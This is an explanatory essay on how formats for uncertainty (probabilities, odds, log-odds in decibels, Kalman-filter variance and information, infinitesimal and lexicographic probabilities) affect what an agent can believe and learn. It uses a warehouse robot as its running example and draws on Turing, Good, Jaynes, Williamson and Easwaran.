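# How the representation of uncertainty shapes what an agent can believe and learn

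## What does an agent need from a representation of uncertainty?

A representation of uncertainty is a format for recording how strongly an agent believes something. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs that could be wrong, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. The standard format is probability, a number between 0 and 1, and most of statistics and much of the philosophy of belief are based on it. There are many other formats, and Cuzzolin (2021), in *Uncertainty measures*, gives a timeline of eleven approaches that researchers proposed between 1921 and 2001. According to Cuzzolin, a theory of uncertainty typically has a mathematical object that encodes the uncertain state and an operator for reasoning with it.

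The choice of representation affects which beliefs an agent can hold. Some representations cannot express that an agent has no idea. Some allow a belief so firm that no later evidence can change it, while others rule such beliefs out.

### Credence, odds and conditioning

A warehouse robot is about to drive down an aisle. It believes the aisle is clear, at odds of 999 to 1. Its sensor is 10 times as likely to read "blocked" when the aisle is blocked as when it is clear.

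Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it. A credence of 1 means certainty that the possibility holds, and 0 means certainty that it doesn't. Credences that follow the laws of probability are never negative and sum to 1 over all the possibilities. The robot therefore has a credence of 0.999 in "clear" and 0.001 in "blocked".

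Odds carry the same information as probabilities. The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so if a horse's odds of winning are 7 to 5, its probability of winning is 7/12. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) compares the two forms to saying that a traveller is two thirds of the way there or that she has covered twice the distance that remains.

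Now a "blocked" reading comes in. To follow the update step by step, suppose that the sensor gives this reading in 90% of blocked aisles and in 9% of clear ones. Before the reading, the robot's credence covers four possibilities:

- clear, and no "blocked" reading: 0.90909
- clear, and a "blocked" reading: 0.08991
- blocked, and a "blocked" reading: 0.0009
- blocked, and no "blocked" reading: 0.0001

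The reading rules out the first and last possibilities. The robot sets their credences to zero and scales up the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again, which puts "clear" at 0.9901 and "blocked" at 0.0099. The scaling keeps their ratio the same because the reading alone gives no reason to favour one over the other. This procedure is called conditioning, and it replaces each credence with the agent's credence conditional on what it has learned. The conditional probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E is P(H and E) / P(E), which is defined only when P(E) is above zero.

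Bayes' rule arrives at the same result from different inputs:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Bayes' rule turns the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. People often confuse the two, which can differ widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates from official figures that 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, but only 8.2% of Americans of that age died that year. Bayes' rule gets the second figure from the first by multiplying 0.57 by the number of deaths (2.4 million) and dividing by the number of people aged 75 or older (16.6 million). For the robot, the calculation is 0.09 × 0.999 / 0.09081, which again comes to 0.9901.

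In odds the rule is shorter:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The ratio is 10 for "blocked" and therefore 1/10 for "clear". The calculation no longer uses the overall probability of the evidence or the separate figures of 90% and 9%. A worse sensor that gave the reading in 50% of blocked aisles and 5% of clear ones would change the robot's belief just as much each time it gave that reading.

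The readings are independent given the truth, meaning that if we know whether the aisle is blocked, one reading carries no information about the next. The robot can therefore multiply by 1/10 each time. A smear on the lens would break this assumption by producing the same false reading repeatedly, so the second and third readings would add almost nothing to the first. The table compares this robot with one that started out certain, over four "blocked" readings.

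| "Blocked" readings | Odds that the aisle is clear | Credence in "clear" | Credence of a robot that began at exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9 to 1 | 0.9901 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.99 to 1 | 0.9090 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.999 to 1 | 0.49975 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0999 to 1 | 0.0908 | 1 |

After three "blocked" readings, the first robot's credence that the aisle is blocked is about one half, and after a fourth it believes the aisle is blocked. The second robot's credence stays at 0 however many readings it gets. It started with a credence of 0 in "blocked", so its credence in "blocked, and a 'blocked' reading" is also 0, and scaling 0 gives 0.

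### Strong belief, even odds and ignorance

Before any reading comes in, the two robots look alike because both drive. A belief short of certainty, however strong, differs from certainty in how it responds to contrary evidence. A robot that starts at 0.999999 needs six readings to reach about even odds, while the first robot needed three, but it does reach them. An agent that gives a proposition a credence of 1 also gives its negation a credence of 0, so being certain of the proposition means treating its negation as impossible. Whether a rational agent should ever use either number for an ordinary matter of fact is debated.

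A probability near 0.5 can represent either indifference or ignorance. After three readings, the first robot assigns a probability of 0.49975 because the readings almost exactly offset its strong initial belief. This is indifference, meaning even odds on good grounds. Now suppose another robot has just arrived in an unfamiliar warehouse, with no map, no record of past trips and no readings yet. If its designers insist on a number, 0.5 is the natural choice, but the robot is in a state of ignorance, meaning it has no grounds for any number.

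The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* illustrates the contrast with two coins, an irregular one from an archaeological dig and a euro that extensive testing has shown to be fair. A person who must name a single probability for heads will name 0.5 for both, based on a lack of information about the old coin and a great deal of information about the euro. John Maynard Keynes drew the same distinction in 1921 with two urns of black and white balls, one known to be half black and the other of unknown composition. According to Hill's *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018), Keynes held that the probability of drawing white is 1/2 for both urns, but that the argument for this figure has more weight for the known urn.

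Defenders of single probabilities reply that the difference does show up, but only in the agent's other credences. Suppose someone spreads their credence evenly over every possible bias of the old coin and then sees it land heads ten times in a row. Their credence in heads on the next toss rises from 1/2 to 11/12. The same run from the euro, which they are sure is fair, would leave their credence at 1/2. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls the belief about the euro more resilient. This is a good reply for coins and urns, where the agent can also have credences about the bias or the mix of balls. It is less helpful for the robots. If each stores only one number for "clear", and both trust the sensor equally, the next "blocked" reading takes both from about 0.5 to about 0.09, and nothing they store records which of them had grounds for its earlier number.

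The name "principle of indifference" can be confusing. Under this principle, an agent with no grounds for preferring one outcome to another believes each equally, which in practice usually means assigning them equal probabilities. Equal probabilities represent indifference, but the principle assigns them to an agent that is ignorant. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, shows the problem with an example from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and nobody knows which. Treating the three equally gives France a probability of 1/3. But if Ireland and Great Britain are grouped together as the British Isles, treating the two options equally gives France 1/2. An agent can avoid this contradiction only if it knows which way of dividing up the possibilities is right, and then it is no longer completely ignorant. Norton adds that a probability of 0 can't represent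 "no idea" either, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so can't all be 0, and because an outcome with a prior probability of 0 keeps it whatever the agent learns.

### Representation, prior, update rule and decision rule

When an agent ends up with a bad belief, or acts badly on a good one, the cause is often something other than the format in which it stores its beliefs.

"Representation" here means only the format in which uncertainty is expressed. Besides probabilities and odds, three other formats matter here. Log-odds are the logarithms of odds, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* uses them to turn the multiplication in the odds form of the rule into addition. A ranking function gives each proposition a degree of disbelief, from 0 if the agent does not disbelieve it up to infinity. A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one agent's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia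 of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee, with one function for each member's opinions.

The prior is the content the agent has before the evidence in question arrives. A robot that began at odds of 9 to 1 would, after the same three readings, have a credence of only 0.009 in "clear", using the same format and arithmetic. Conditioning by itself does not determine the prior, and sometimes it does not even determine whether evidence should raise or lower the agent's confidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether an agent that has seen a hundred black ravens and no other kind should grow more confident that the next one will be black depends on its prior. Some priors that obey every law of probability make the agent less confident. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias,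 which for them means roughly that the agent spreads its credence evenly unless it has a reason not to.

The update rule takes the agent from its old state to its new one. The most common rule is conditioning, which assumes that the agent becomes certain of the evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that stays uncertain. Suppose the reading arrives over a poor radio link, and the robot is only 80% sure that the signal was "blocked". Under Jeffrey's rule, its new credence is 0.8 times the credence it would have after a "blocked" reading (0.9901) plus 0.2 times the credence it would have after no such reading (0.9999). Its credence falls to about 0.992, a smaller drop than a clean signal would have caused.

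The decision rule turns beliefs and values into action. If a detour means a loss of 5 units and a collision a loss of 100, a robot that minimises expected loss drives on whenever its credence in "blocked" is below 0.05. It therefore continues after one "blocked" reading and takes the detour after two. If a collision means a loss of 1,000 instead, the robot takes the detour after one reading, though its belief is the same. A robot that considered only the worst possible outcome would take the detour from the start, when its credence that the way is clear is 0.999, and would do so at any other credence below 1.

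Beliefs determine choices even less when they are represented by credal sets. Hill considers an agent whose set puts the chance of black from the unknown urn anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and the chance of black from the known urn at exactly 0.5. One rule ranks bets by their worst case in the set, so the agent prefers the known urn whichever colour it bets on. Another rule averages the worst and best cases, and with equal weights the two urns tie. Under a third rule, the agent prefers one bet to another only if it is better under every probability function in the set, so the agent does not rank the two urns. Someone who saw only the choices could easily mistake this single state of belief for three different ones.

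The robot that never moves is stuck because its format allows a credence of exactly 1, its prior gave "clear" that credence, and conditioning kept it there. The robot could move if the format excluded 1, if the prior were 0.999999, or if the update rule let the agent revise a certainty.

### Four tests

We can judge a format first by which states of belief it can express. Probability can express certainty, impossibility and many degrees of strong belief, but a single probability for a single proposition cannot distinguish indifference from ignorance.

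It also matters whether finite evidence can bring an agent into a given state. If the agent uses probabilities, finite evidence can make it certain of some things but not others. An agent that conditions on a sensor reading gives a credence of 1 to having received that reading and to everything that follows logically from it. But no finite run of readings from the robot's sensor can raise its credence about the aisle from 0.999 to 1, because each reading multiplies the odds by a finite number.

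The third test is whether the agent can leave the state. The robot can give up a strong belief after three readings, but under conditioning it can never give up a certainty. This includes certainty about its own past readings, which is a problem if one of them was a memory error.

Finally, an agent needs a representation small enough to store. For one aisle, which is either clear or blocked, a robot needs only one probability. For 20 aisles, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and a robot that assigns a probability to each must store all but one of those probabilities (the last follows because they sum to 1). The Temple University lecture notes *Uncertain Reasoning* describe this need for a joint distribution over all the variables as a major problem in using statistical inference for AI. The computer scientist Judea Pearl designed Bayesian networks to avoid this problem by making assumptions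 about which variables are independent of which. If the robot treats all 20 aisles as independent, it needs only 20 numbers, but it can't represent that one toppled shelf tends to block two neighbouring aisles at once.

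## What changes when probabilities are rewritten as log-odds?

The log-odds of a proposition are the logarithm of its odds. Any base will do, since the base only sets the size of the unit. With base 10 and a factor of 10 in front, the unit is the decibel, which engineers also use for loudness:

log-odds in decibels (dB) = 10 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Even odds are 0 dB, odds of 10 to 1 are 10 dB, odds of 100 to 1 are 20 dB, and odds of 1 to 10 are −10 dB. A log-odds value of L dB converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−L/10)). Each probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one finite log-odds value, and vice versa, so the two scales carry the same information over that range.

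The arithmetic of updating does change. Instead of multiplying by the likelihood ratio, the agent adds its logarithm, which statisticians call the weight of evidence:

new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of evidence

The warehouse robot starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the aisle is clear, which is almost exactly 30 dB. Each "blocked" reading has a likelihood ratio of 1/10 for "clear", so it lowers the log-odds by 10 dB.

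| "Blocked" readings | Log-odds that the aisle is clear | Credence in "clear" | Fall in credence from the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 dB | 0.999 | |
| 1 | 20 dB | 0.9901 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 10 dB | 0.9090 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0 dB | 0.49975 | 0.409 |
| 4 | −10 dB | 0.0908 | 0.409 |

Measured in log-odds, each of the first three readings took the robot a third of the way to even odds, even though the first changed its credence only slightly.

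In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good argues against measuring the support for a hypothesis by how much its probability rises, because equal rises can require different amounts of evidence. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to 1 both add 1/4, but the first takes about 4.8 dB of evidence and no finite amount is enough for the second.

### Weight of evidence from Turing to Jaynes

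The mathematician Alan Turing used this arithmetic to attack German naval ciphers in the Second World War. Turing explains in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (published in 2015) that a codebreaker sometimes has to multiply thousands of likelihood ratios, and that adding their logarithms is easier. His unit was the deciban, which is the same as the decibel.

Turing gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The odds start at 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The fact that the man died in bed adds 4.3 decibans, his father's death from heart failure adds 3.8, and his having a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. Turing made up the statistics. Adding the decibans is valid only if the three facts are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who don't.

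Good was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941. In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Good (1979) traces the name "deciban" to the town of Banbury, which supplied the printed sheets on which the codebreakers recorded their scores. The codebreaking was still secret when Good wrote a textbook on the method, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Zabell (2023), in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, points out that the textbook omits Banbury and presents the unit as borrowed from acoustics. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already written about "weight of evidence" in 1878, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Did Alan Turing Invent the Bayes factor?* notes that articles promoting Bayes factors were in print before Turing used them.

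The physicist E. T. Jaynes later taught the method in decibels, in a draft chapter, *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), that became part of *Probability Theory* (2003). He tried rewriting the chapter with natural logarithms, which make the formulas neater, but changed it back because readers have no feel for them. He preferred decibels to probabilities for a similar reason. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 means little to most people, but with some practice the difference between 30 and 40 dB becomes clear. Arbital uses base 2 instead and counts in bits, where each bit doubles the odds and is worth about 3 dB.

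Because weights of evidence add up, it also makes sense to average them, as Turing did to estimate in advance how well a codebreaking procedure would work. The same calculation separates the robot's sensor from the worse one with the same likelihood ratio. A "blocked" reading from either adds 10 dB towards "blocked", but when the aisle is blocked, the robot's sensor gives that reading 90% of the time and the worse one only half the time. Including the looks that don't give that reading, which are evidence for "clear", the first sensor provides an average of 8.0 dB per look towards "blocked" and the second 3.6 dB. A robot that starts at 30 dB in favour of "clear" would therefore need about four looks at a blocked aisle to reach even odds with the first sensor, and about eight with the second.

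### Are 0 and 1 probabilities?

A probability of 0.9999 is 40 dB, and 0.99999 is 50 dB. The log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1 and fall without limit as it approaches 0, so no finite number of decibels corresponds to either 1 or 0. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, published on Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that neither number should count as a probability.

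Yudkowsky argues that probabilities, odds and log-odds are equally legitimate ways to write down uncertainty. On the probability scale, certainty looks easy to reach, because 1 is only 0.00001 away from 0.99999. In log-odds, the distance between two degrees of belief is the amount of evidence it takes to get from one to the other, and certainty is infinitely far from any uncertain belief. Mathematicians leave infinity out of the real numbers because it breaks the rules of arithmetic. Probabilities of 0 and 1 cause similar trouble, since Bayes' rule gives no answer if an agent observes something it had assigned a probability of 0. Yudkowsky therefore proposes leaving them out of probability theory.

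This is a good description of the robot that began with a credence of exactly 1. Its log-odds are infinite, and subtracting 10 leaves them infinite. But the description has several problems as a proposal about probability theory.

The laws of probability assign 1 to a logical truth such as "the aisle is clear or it isn't" and 0 to a contradiction such as "the aisle is clear and it isn't". Yudkowsky replies that apparently exhaustive lists tend to have gaps. A die might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor, so a result from 1 to 6 is not quite certain. That is true, but "a result from 1 to 6, or anything else" has no gaps, so its probability is 1. Yudkowsky considers such a catch-all but dislikes it, and hopes for a version of the theory that needs no special symbol for certainty. He does not supply one, and he concedes that theorems which rely on probabilities summing to 1 would need new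 proofs.

Ordinary updating also uses both 0 and 1, since conditioning sets the probabilities of some possibilities to 0 and makes the rest sum to 1. Even under Jeffrey's rule, the robot's credences in the two possible radio signals had to sum to 1.

Probabilities of 0 are also hard to avoid with continuous quantities. If the robot spreads its credence smoothly over every position in a 50-metre aisle, each exact point gets a probability of 0, though the robot must be at one of them. A probability of 0 here does not mean that the robot considers the position impossible.

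The most serious problem is that a change of scale can't show which beliefs are rational. If a probability of 1 and log-odds of infinity express the same belief, we could just as well accept the infinity as reject the 1. Another scale can also make certainty look close. For example, we could write each probability as the angle whose squared sine equals it, so that impossibility is 0°, even odds are 45° and certainty is 90°. The robot's initial credence of 0.999 would then be 88.2°, less than two degrees from certainty, but that wouldn't show that the robot can reach certainty.

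Yudkowsky answers that distances measure evidence in log-odds but not in angles. Good's survey supports this. If the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis and under its negation, and if weights add up, then the weight must be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, apart from the choice of unit. So log-odds are not an arbitrary choice. But they are special because of how conditioning treats evidence, and conditioning does the same thing in every notation. The earlier table, for example, used ordinary probabilities to show that a robot with a credence of 1 can't learn.

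An agent that starts at finite log-odds and receives finitely many pieces of evidence, each of finite weight, ends at finite log-odds, so such evidence cannot make it certain.

A single piece of evidence can have infinite weight. Suppose an agent thinks a coin may have two heads, and then sees it land tails. A two-headed coin can't land tails, so the weight of evidence is minus infinity, and one toss takes the agent from any finite log-odds to a credence of 0. Similarly, if the robot's designers assumed that the sensor never reads "blocked" in a clear aisle, a single "blocked" reading would make the robot certain that the aisle was blocked, and later readings could not change that. To prevent certainty about the aisle, the designers must keep 0 and 1 out of the prior and also keep 0 out of the probabilities they assign to readings.

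Good's 1950 book gives a practical reason for caution about infinite weights. If the only explanation we can think of was very improbable to begin with, that is evidence that we have overlooked another one. This counts against Sherlock Holmes's rule that we must accept an improbable hypothesis if it is the only one that explains the facts. In Good's terms, the facts give such a hypothesis an infinite likelihood ratio.

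### What log-odds make harder

The log-odds of mutually exclusive events can't be added the way their probabilities can. Each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, so the probability of rolling a number from 1 to 4 is 4/6. In log-odds, measured in decibels, each face is at −7 dB and the four together are at +3 dB. Getting the second figure from the first usually means converting to probabilities, adding them and converting back.

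This also complicates updating when a hypothesis covers several possibilities. Suppose nine out of ten blockages are pallets and the rest are spills on the floor. The sensor reads "blocked" for 99% of pallets but only 9% of spills, the same rate as for a clear aisle. The rate over all blockages is still 90%.

Now the robot looks down the aisle and the sensor does not read "blocked". This result has a probability of 0.91 if the aisle is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked, so it adds 9.6 dB to the log-odds of "clear". A second such result adds only 0.4 dB, and a third less than 0.01 dB. The first result makes a pallet very unlikely, so anything still blocking the aisle is probably a spill, which the sensor can't distinguish from a clear floor.

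The readings are independent if we know whether the aisle has a pallet, has a spill or is clear, but not if we know only that it is blocked. Jaynes discusses this limit in *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*. We can still add the weights, but the weight of each new reading depends on the ones before it.

The robot can get fixed weights back by comparing specific hypotheses in pairs. Every time the sensor fails to read "blocked", "clear" gains 19.6 dB on "pallet" and nothing on "spill". With many hypotheses, it is more convenient to store one score for each, as Good's 1950 book does with what it calls relative plausibilities. If the robot's initial credence of 0.001 in "blocked" is split nine to one between pallets and spills, its scores could be:

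- clear: 0 dB
- pallet: −30.5 dB
- spill: −40 dB

Adding 40 to each score gives 40, 9.5 and 0, which represent the same beliefs because only the differences between scores matter. To recover probabilities, the robot divides each score by 10, raises 10 to that power and divides each result by the total of the results. Neural networks that choose among several options usually do the same with natural logarithms. Their scores are called logits, and the function that converts them to probabilities is the softmax. We therefore can't infer anything about the probability of one of many options from its logit alone.

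Comparing hypotheses in pairs also leaves out any that nobody has listed. In an example from Jaynes, ten of a factory's eleven machines make one defective widget in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector takes a box from one of the machines at random, so the log-odds that it came from the eleventh machine start at −10 dB. Each defective widget adds 3 dB. *Multiple hypothesis testing* calculates that if the inspector tests 50 widgets and all are defective, the log-odds rise to +140 dB. Yet nobody would believe that only a third of the widgets in this box are defective.

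The 140 dB figure is correct as a comparison of the two machines. But a machine that produced only defective widgets would explain the results far better, gaining 239 dB on the one-in-three machine over the same 50 tests. Even if that hypothesis started 200 dB behind, it would end up more probable. Turing similarly warns that there may always be theories about a cipher that no one has suggested yet.

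### Certainty and ignorance in the Kalman filter

The choice of scale has a similar effect on estimates of quantities. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, such as a robot's position in an aisle. It stores a best estimate and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. For several quantities, it stores a covariance matrix, which also records how their errors vary together.

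Suppose the robot estimates that it is 10 metres down the aisle, with a variance of 4. A range sensor whose errors have a variance of 1 then measures 12 metres. The filter moves the estimate towards the measurement by a fraction called the gain:

gain = robot's variance / (robot's variance + sensor's variance)

The gain is 4/5, so the new estimate is 11.6 metres. The new variance is 0.8, which is the old variance multiplied by 1 minus the gain.

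The information form of the filter instead stores the inverse of the variance, called the information. The robot starts with information of 1/4 and the measurement adds 1, for a total of 1.25, which is again a variance of 0.8. In place of the estimate, the filter stores the estimate multiplied by the information, so that this too can be updated by addition, as log-odds are. The robot's initial 2.5 plus the measurement's 12 gives 14.5, and dividing by 1.25 gives the new estimate, 11.6.

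| | Variance | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the position | 0 | infinite |
| The robot before the measurement | 4 | 0.25 |
| The robot after the measurement | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Total ignorance of the position | infinite | 0 |

If the robot starts with a variance of 0, its gain is 0 and it ignores every measurement, like the robot that was certain the aisle was clear. If it starts with information of 0, it adopts the first measurement, 12 metres with a variance of 1. A program that stores variances can't represent this second starting point with an ordinary number, so programmers often use a very large variance instead. If a programmer forgets to set the starting values and the computer fills them with zeros, the robot begins completely certain if the program stores variances, but completely ignorant if it stores information.

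A smooth, reversible change of scale doesn't change beliefs between the extremes, but it can change whether the extremes are finite numbers. It can also affect anything that depends on the scale, such as whether a prior counts as uniform, how large a step a learning algorithm takes, or how a computer rounds.

Movement, unlike measurement, is simpler to compute with variances than in the information form. When the robot drives on, its wheels slip a little, which makes its position less certain. If the slippage has a variance of 0.5, the filter adds 0.5 to the robot's variance. The same step in the information form requires a division. Movement can also end a variance of 0. A robot that was certain of its position has a variance of 0.5 after driving on, and the next measurement has a gain of one third. The variance stays at 0, and measurements continue to have no effect, only if the robot's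 designers assumed that its wheels never slip.

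## Can an agent learn from something it had given probability zero?

Conditioning computes the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E as a ratio, P(H and E) / P(E). The effect of a zero depends on whether it appears only in the numerator or also in the denominator.

For the robot that began certain that its aisle was clear, only the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero. The rule still gives an answer, but the probability of "blocked" stays at 0.

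Now suppose a ceiling camera reports that something is in the aisle, and the robot's designers assumed that the camera never reports this when the aisle is clear. The robot gave the report a probability of 0. Its new credences in "blocked" and "clear" are therefore both 0 / 0, which is undefined, so the robot is left with no belief about the aisle.

### Regularity and Cromwell's rule

An agent can avoid this problem by never giving probability 0 to anything that could be true. Philosophers call this requirement regularity, and statisticians call it Cromwell's rule. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), the statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014), by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, applies the requirement only to what is still possible for the agent. This lets a regular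 agent update by conditioning, which gives probability 0 to whatever its evidence has ruled out.

Regularity solves both of the robot's problems. "Blocked" starts with a probability above 0, so the sensor's readings can raise it. The camera's report also has a small positive probability, so the update on it is defined. The philosopher David Lewis defended regularity on both grounds.

Skyrms added an argument from betting. An agent with a credence of 0 in a proposition should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. But if the proposition is possible, the bet is unfair, because the agent might lose a dollar and cannot gain anything.

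Regularity is easy to satisfy with finitely many possibilities, and it is also possible with an endless list of them, for example with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. But it is impossible for the exact positions in a 50-metre aisle. At most one position can have a probability above 1/2, at most two above 1/3, at most 99 above 1/100, and so on. Every position with a positive probability belongs to at least one of these finite groups, so we could put them all in a single list. No list can contain every point on a line, so the positions left off the list must have a probability of 0.

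Lewis and Skyrms proposed using infinitesimals for these cases. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson showed that we can add infinitesimals to the real numbers and keep the ordinary rules of arithmetic, which gives a system called the hyperreal numbers. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used the hyperreals to give every point between 0 and 1 the same infinitesimal probability.

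### A coin that lands heads for ever

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007) that infinitesimals do not save regularity. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. Every toss lands heads only if the first one does and all the later ones do too. The tosses are independent, so:

P(all heads) = 1/2 × P(all heads from the second toss on)

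Suppose a fair coin is tossed once a second forever. Heads on every toss and heads on every toss from the second onward are both endless runs of heads at one-second intervals, and they differ only in when they start. Williamson concludes that they should have the same probability. But the first run also requires heads on the first toss, so it is half as probable as the second. The probability of all heads must then equal half of itself, which is possible only if it is 0, even when infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

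Howson (2016), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that the two events do not match. "All heads" is a single sequence of results, while "all heads from the second toss on" covers two, because the first toss can land either way. If every sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, the pair has twice the probability of the single sequence, as the equation requires. Howson instead gives up the principle, a theorem for ordinary probabilities, that shifting a series of tosses in time leaves their probabilities unchanged.

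Parker (2018) replies in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* that Howson compares sets in a mathematical model, whereas Williamson compared physical events. Suppose the laws of physics are the same at all times, and an event's chance depends only on those laws and the local circumstances. Then a run of heads that starts a second later has the same chance, so a defender of regularity must reject one of these two assumptions.

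Parker also discusses an argument that does not need infinite time. We mark a point on a circle, then the point one radian further round, and so on forever. A full turn is 2π radians, and 2π is irrational, so no two marks coincide. If we rotate all the marks by one radian, each lands on the next, which gives the same set without its first mark. If we choose a point on the circle at random, and rotating a set never changes its probability, then the set has the same probability with or without the first mark, so the probability of choosing the first mark is 0. Parker grants that this argument assumes a perfectly symmetrical random choice is possible.

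Howson's reply shows that a regular model of the coin is consistent. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes infinitesimal probabilities of this kind and accepts that starting one toss later doubles the probability that every toss lands heads. It is hard to believe that a real coin's chances behave this way. The doubling might matter less for an agent's credences, but Parker points out that credences should generally match known chances.

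### Does every difference in belief need a number?

Easwaran argues that regularity is unnecessary. Arguments for it often rely on what he calls the "numerical fallacy", the assumption that probabilities alone must capture everything about an agent's beliefs. In the standard theory, an agent's state of belief also includes a set of possibilities. A contradiction is true in none of them, while "the robot is exactly 10 metres down the aisle" is true in some, so both can have probability 0 without being equally believable.

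One way to make this precise is Easwaran's rule, which counts one proposition as likelier than another if its probability is higher, or if it is true in all the possibilities where the other is true and in some more. "All heads from the second toss on" is then likelier than "all heads", though both have probability 0. Williamson imagines a second coin, first tossed at the same time as the first coin's second toss. Under the rule, an endless run of heads from this coin is neither more nor less likely than either of the other events. With infinitesimal probabilities, "all heads from the second toss on" is twice as likely as "all heads", so the second coin's run must be more or less likely than at least one of them.

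The betting argument has a similar answer. When a bet's expected gain is exactly 0, the agent can check which outcomes are possible and refuse if it could lose but not win.

Easwaran further argues that hyperreal credences have more structure than any physical agent's beliefs could have. He assumes that an agent's credences depend on its physical state and that real numbers can describe that state completely. A rule that assigned hyperreal credences would then have to turn real numbers into infinitesimals. We cannot prove that such a rule exists from the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. Easwaran thinks it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is so complex, and concludes that the infinitesimals are part of the model and not of the agent's beliefs. He accepts hyperreals as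 a tool for calculation. His assumptions about physics could be false, and the argument applies only to Robinson's hyperreals, not to simpler systems of infinitesimals.

### Beliefs in reserve

If an agent uses probabilities of 0, it needs some other way to update when it observes something it had ruled out. Game theorists have worked on this problem because they often need to ask what would happen after a move that nobody will make.

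*Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond, 1992) describes a game in which two players always receive the same payoff. The first player can either stop, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to the second, who chooses whether each gets 2 or 0. Suppose the first player plans to stop, and the second plans to choose 0 if the move ever comes. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone, because the first would get 0 instead of 1 and the second never gets to move. Yet the second player's plan is absurd, since choosing 2 would be better for both. To exclude it, we need to know what the players would believe and do after a move that had probability 0, and the ratio formula doesn't define probabilities conditional on such a move.

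The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. It has to satisfy a product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

If P(B) is above 0, the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B) gives the same answer as the ratio P(A and B) / P(B). If P(B) is 0, the rule becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B). The agent can therefore have a definite belief about how likely A is if B turns out to be true, even though it gives B probability 0. Philosophers call a system of such conditional probabilities a Popper function.

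A lexicographic hierarchy stores several probability distributions in order of priority. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* suggests thinking of the distributions as a series of hypotheses about how the world works. When the agent observes something that its main hypothesis gave probability 0, it discards that hypothesis and uses the next.

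Suppose the robot is certain that the aisle is clear, but has a second distribution in case it isn't. As before, nine out of ten blockages are pallets and the rest are spills.

| | Clear | Pallet | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second distribution | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belief after the camera's report | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Belief after a "blocked" reading as well | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

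The camera's report that something is in the aisle has probability 0 under the first distribution, so the robot replaces that distribution with the second. It then updates as usual. The sensor is 11 times as likely to read "blocked" for a pallet as for a spill, so the next "blocked" reading raises the odds of a pallet over a spill from 9:1 to 99:1.

Infinitesimals can represent the same beliefs in a single distribution. If ε is an infinitesimal, "clear" can have probability 1 − ε, "pallet" 0.9ε and "spill" 0.1ε. After the camera's report, the probability of a pallet is 0.9ε / ε, or 0.9.

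All three methods define how the robot updates on the camera's report, but none lets it learn from its noisy sensor that the aisle is blocked. In the hierarchy, the first distribution gives a "blocked" reading a probability of 0.09, so even a million such readings do not refute it. With infinitesimals, each reading multiplies the odds of "blocked" by 10, but the odds are still infinitesimal after a million readings, because an infinitesimal multiplied by any ordinary number is infinitesimal.

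Easwaran argues, against Lewis and Skyrms, that if a proposition has an infinitesimal probability, an agent can come to believe it only by learning something else that was also infinitely improbable. The robot can learn from ordinary readings only if its prior for "blocked" is a positive real number.

### Three ways to store the same beliefs

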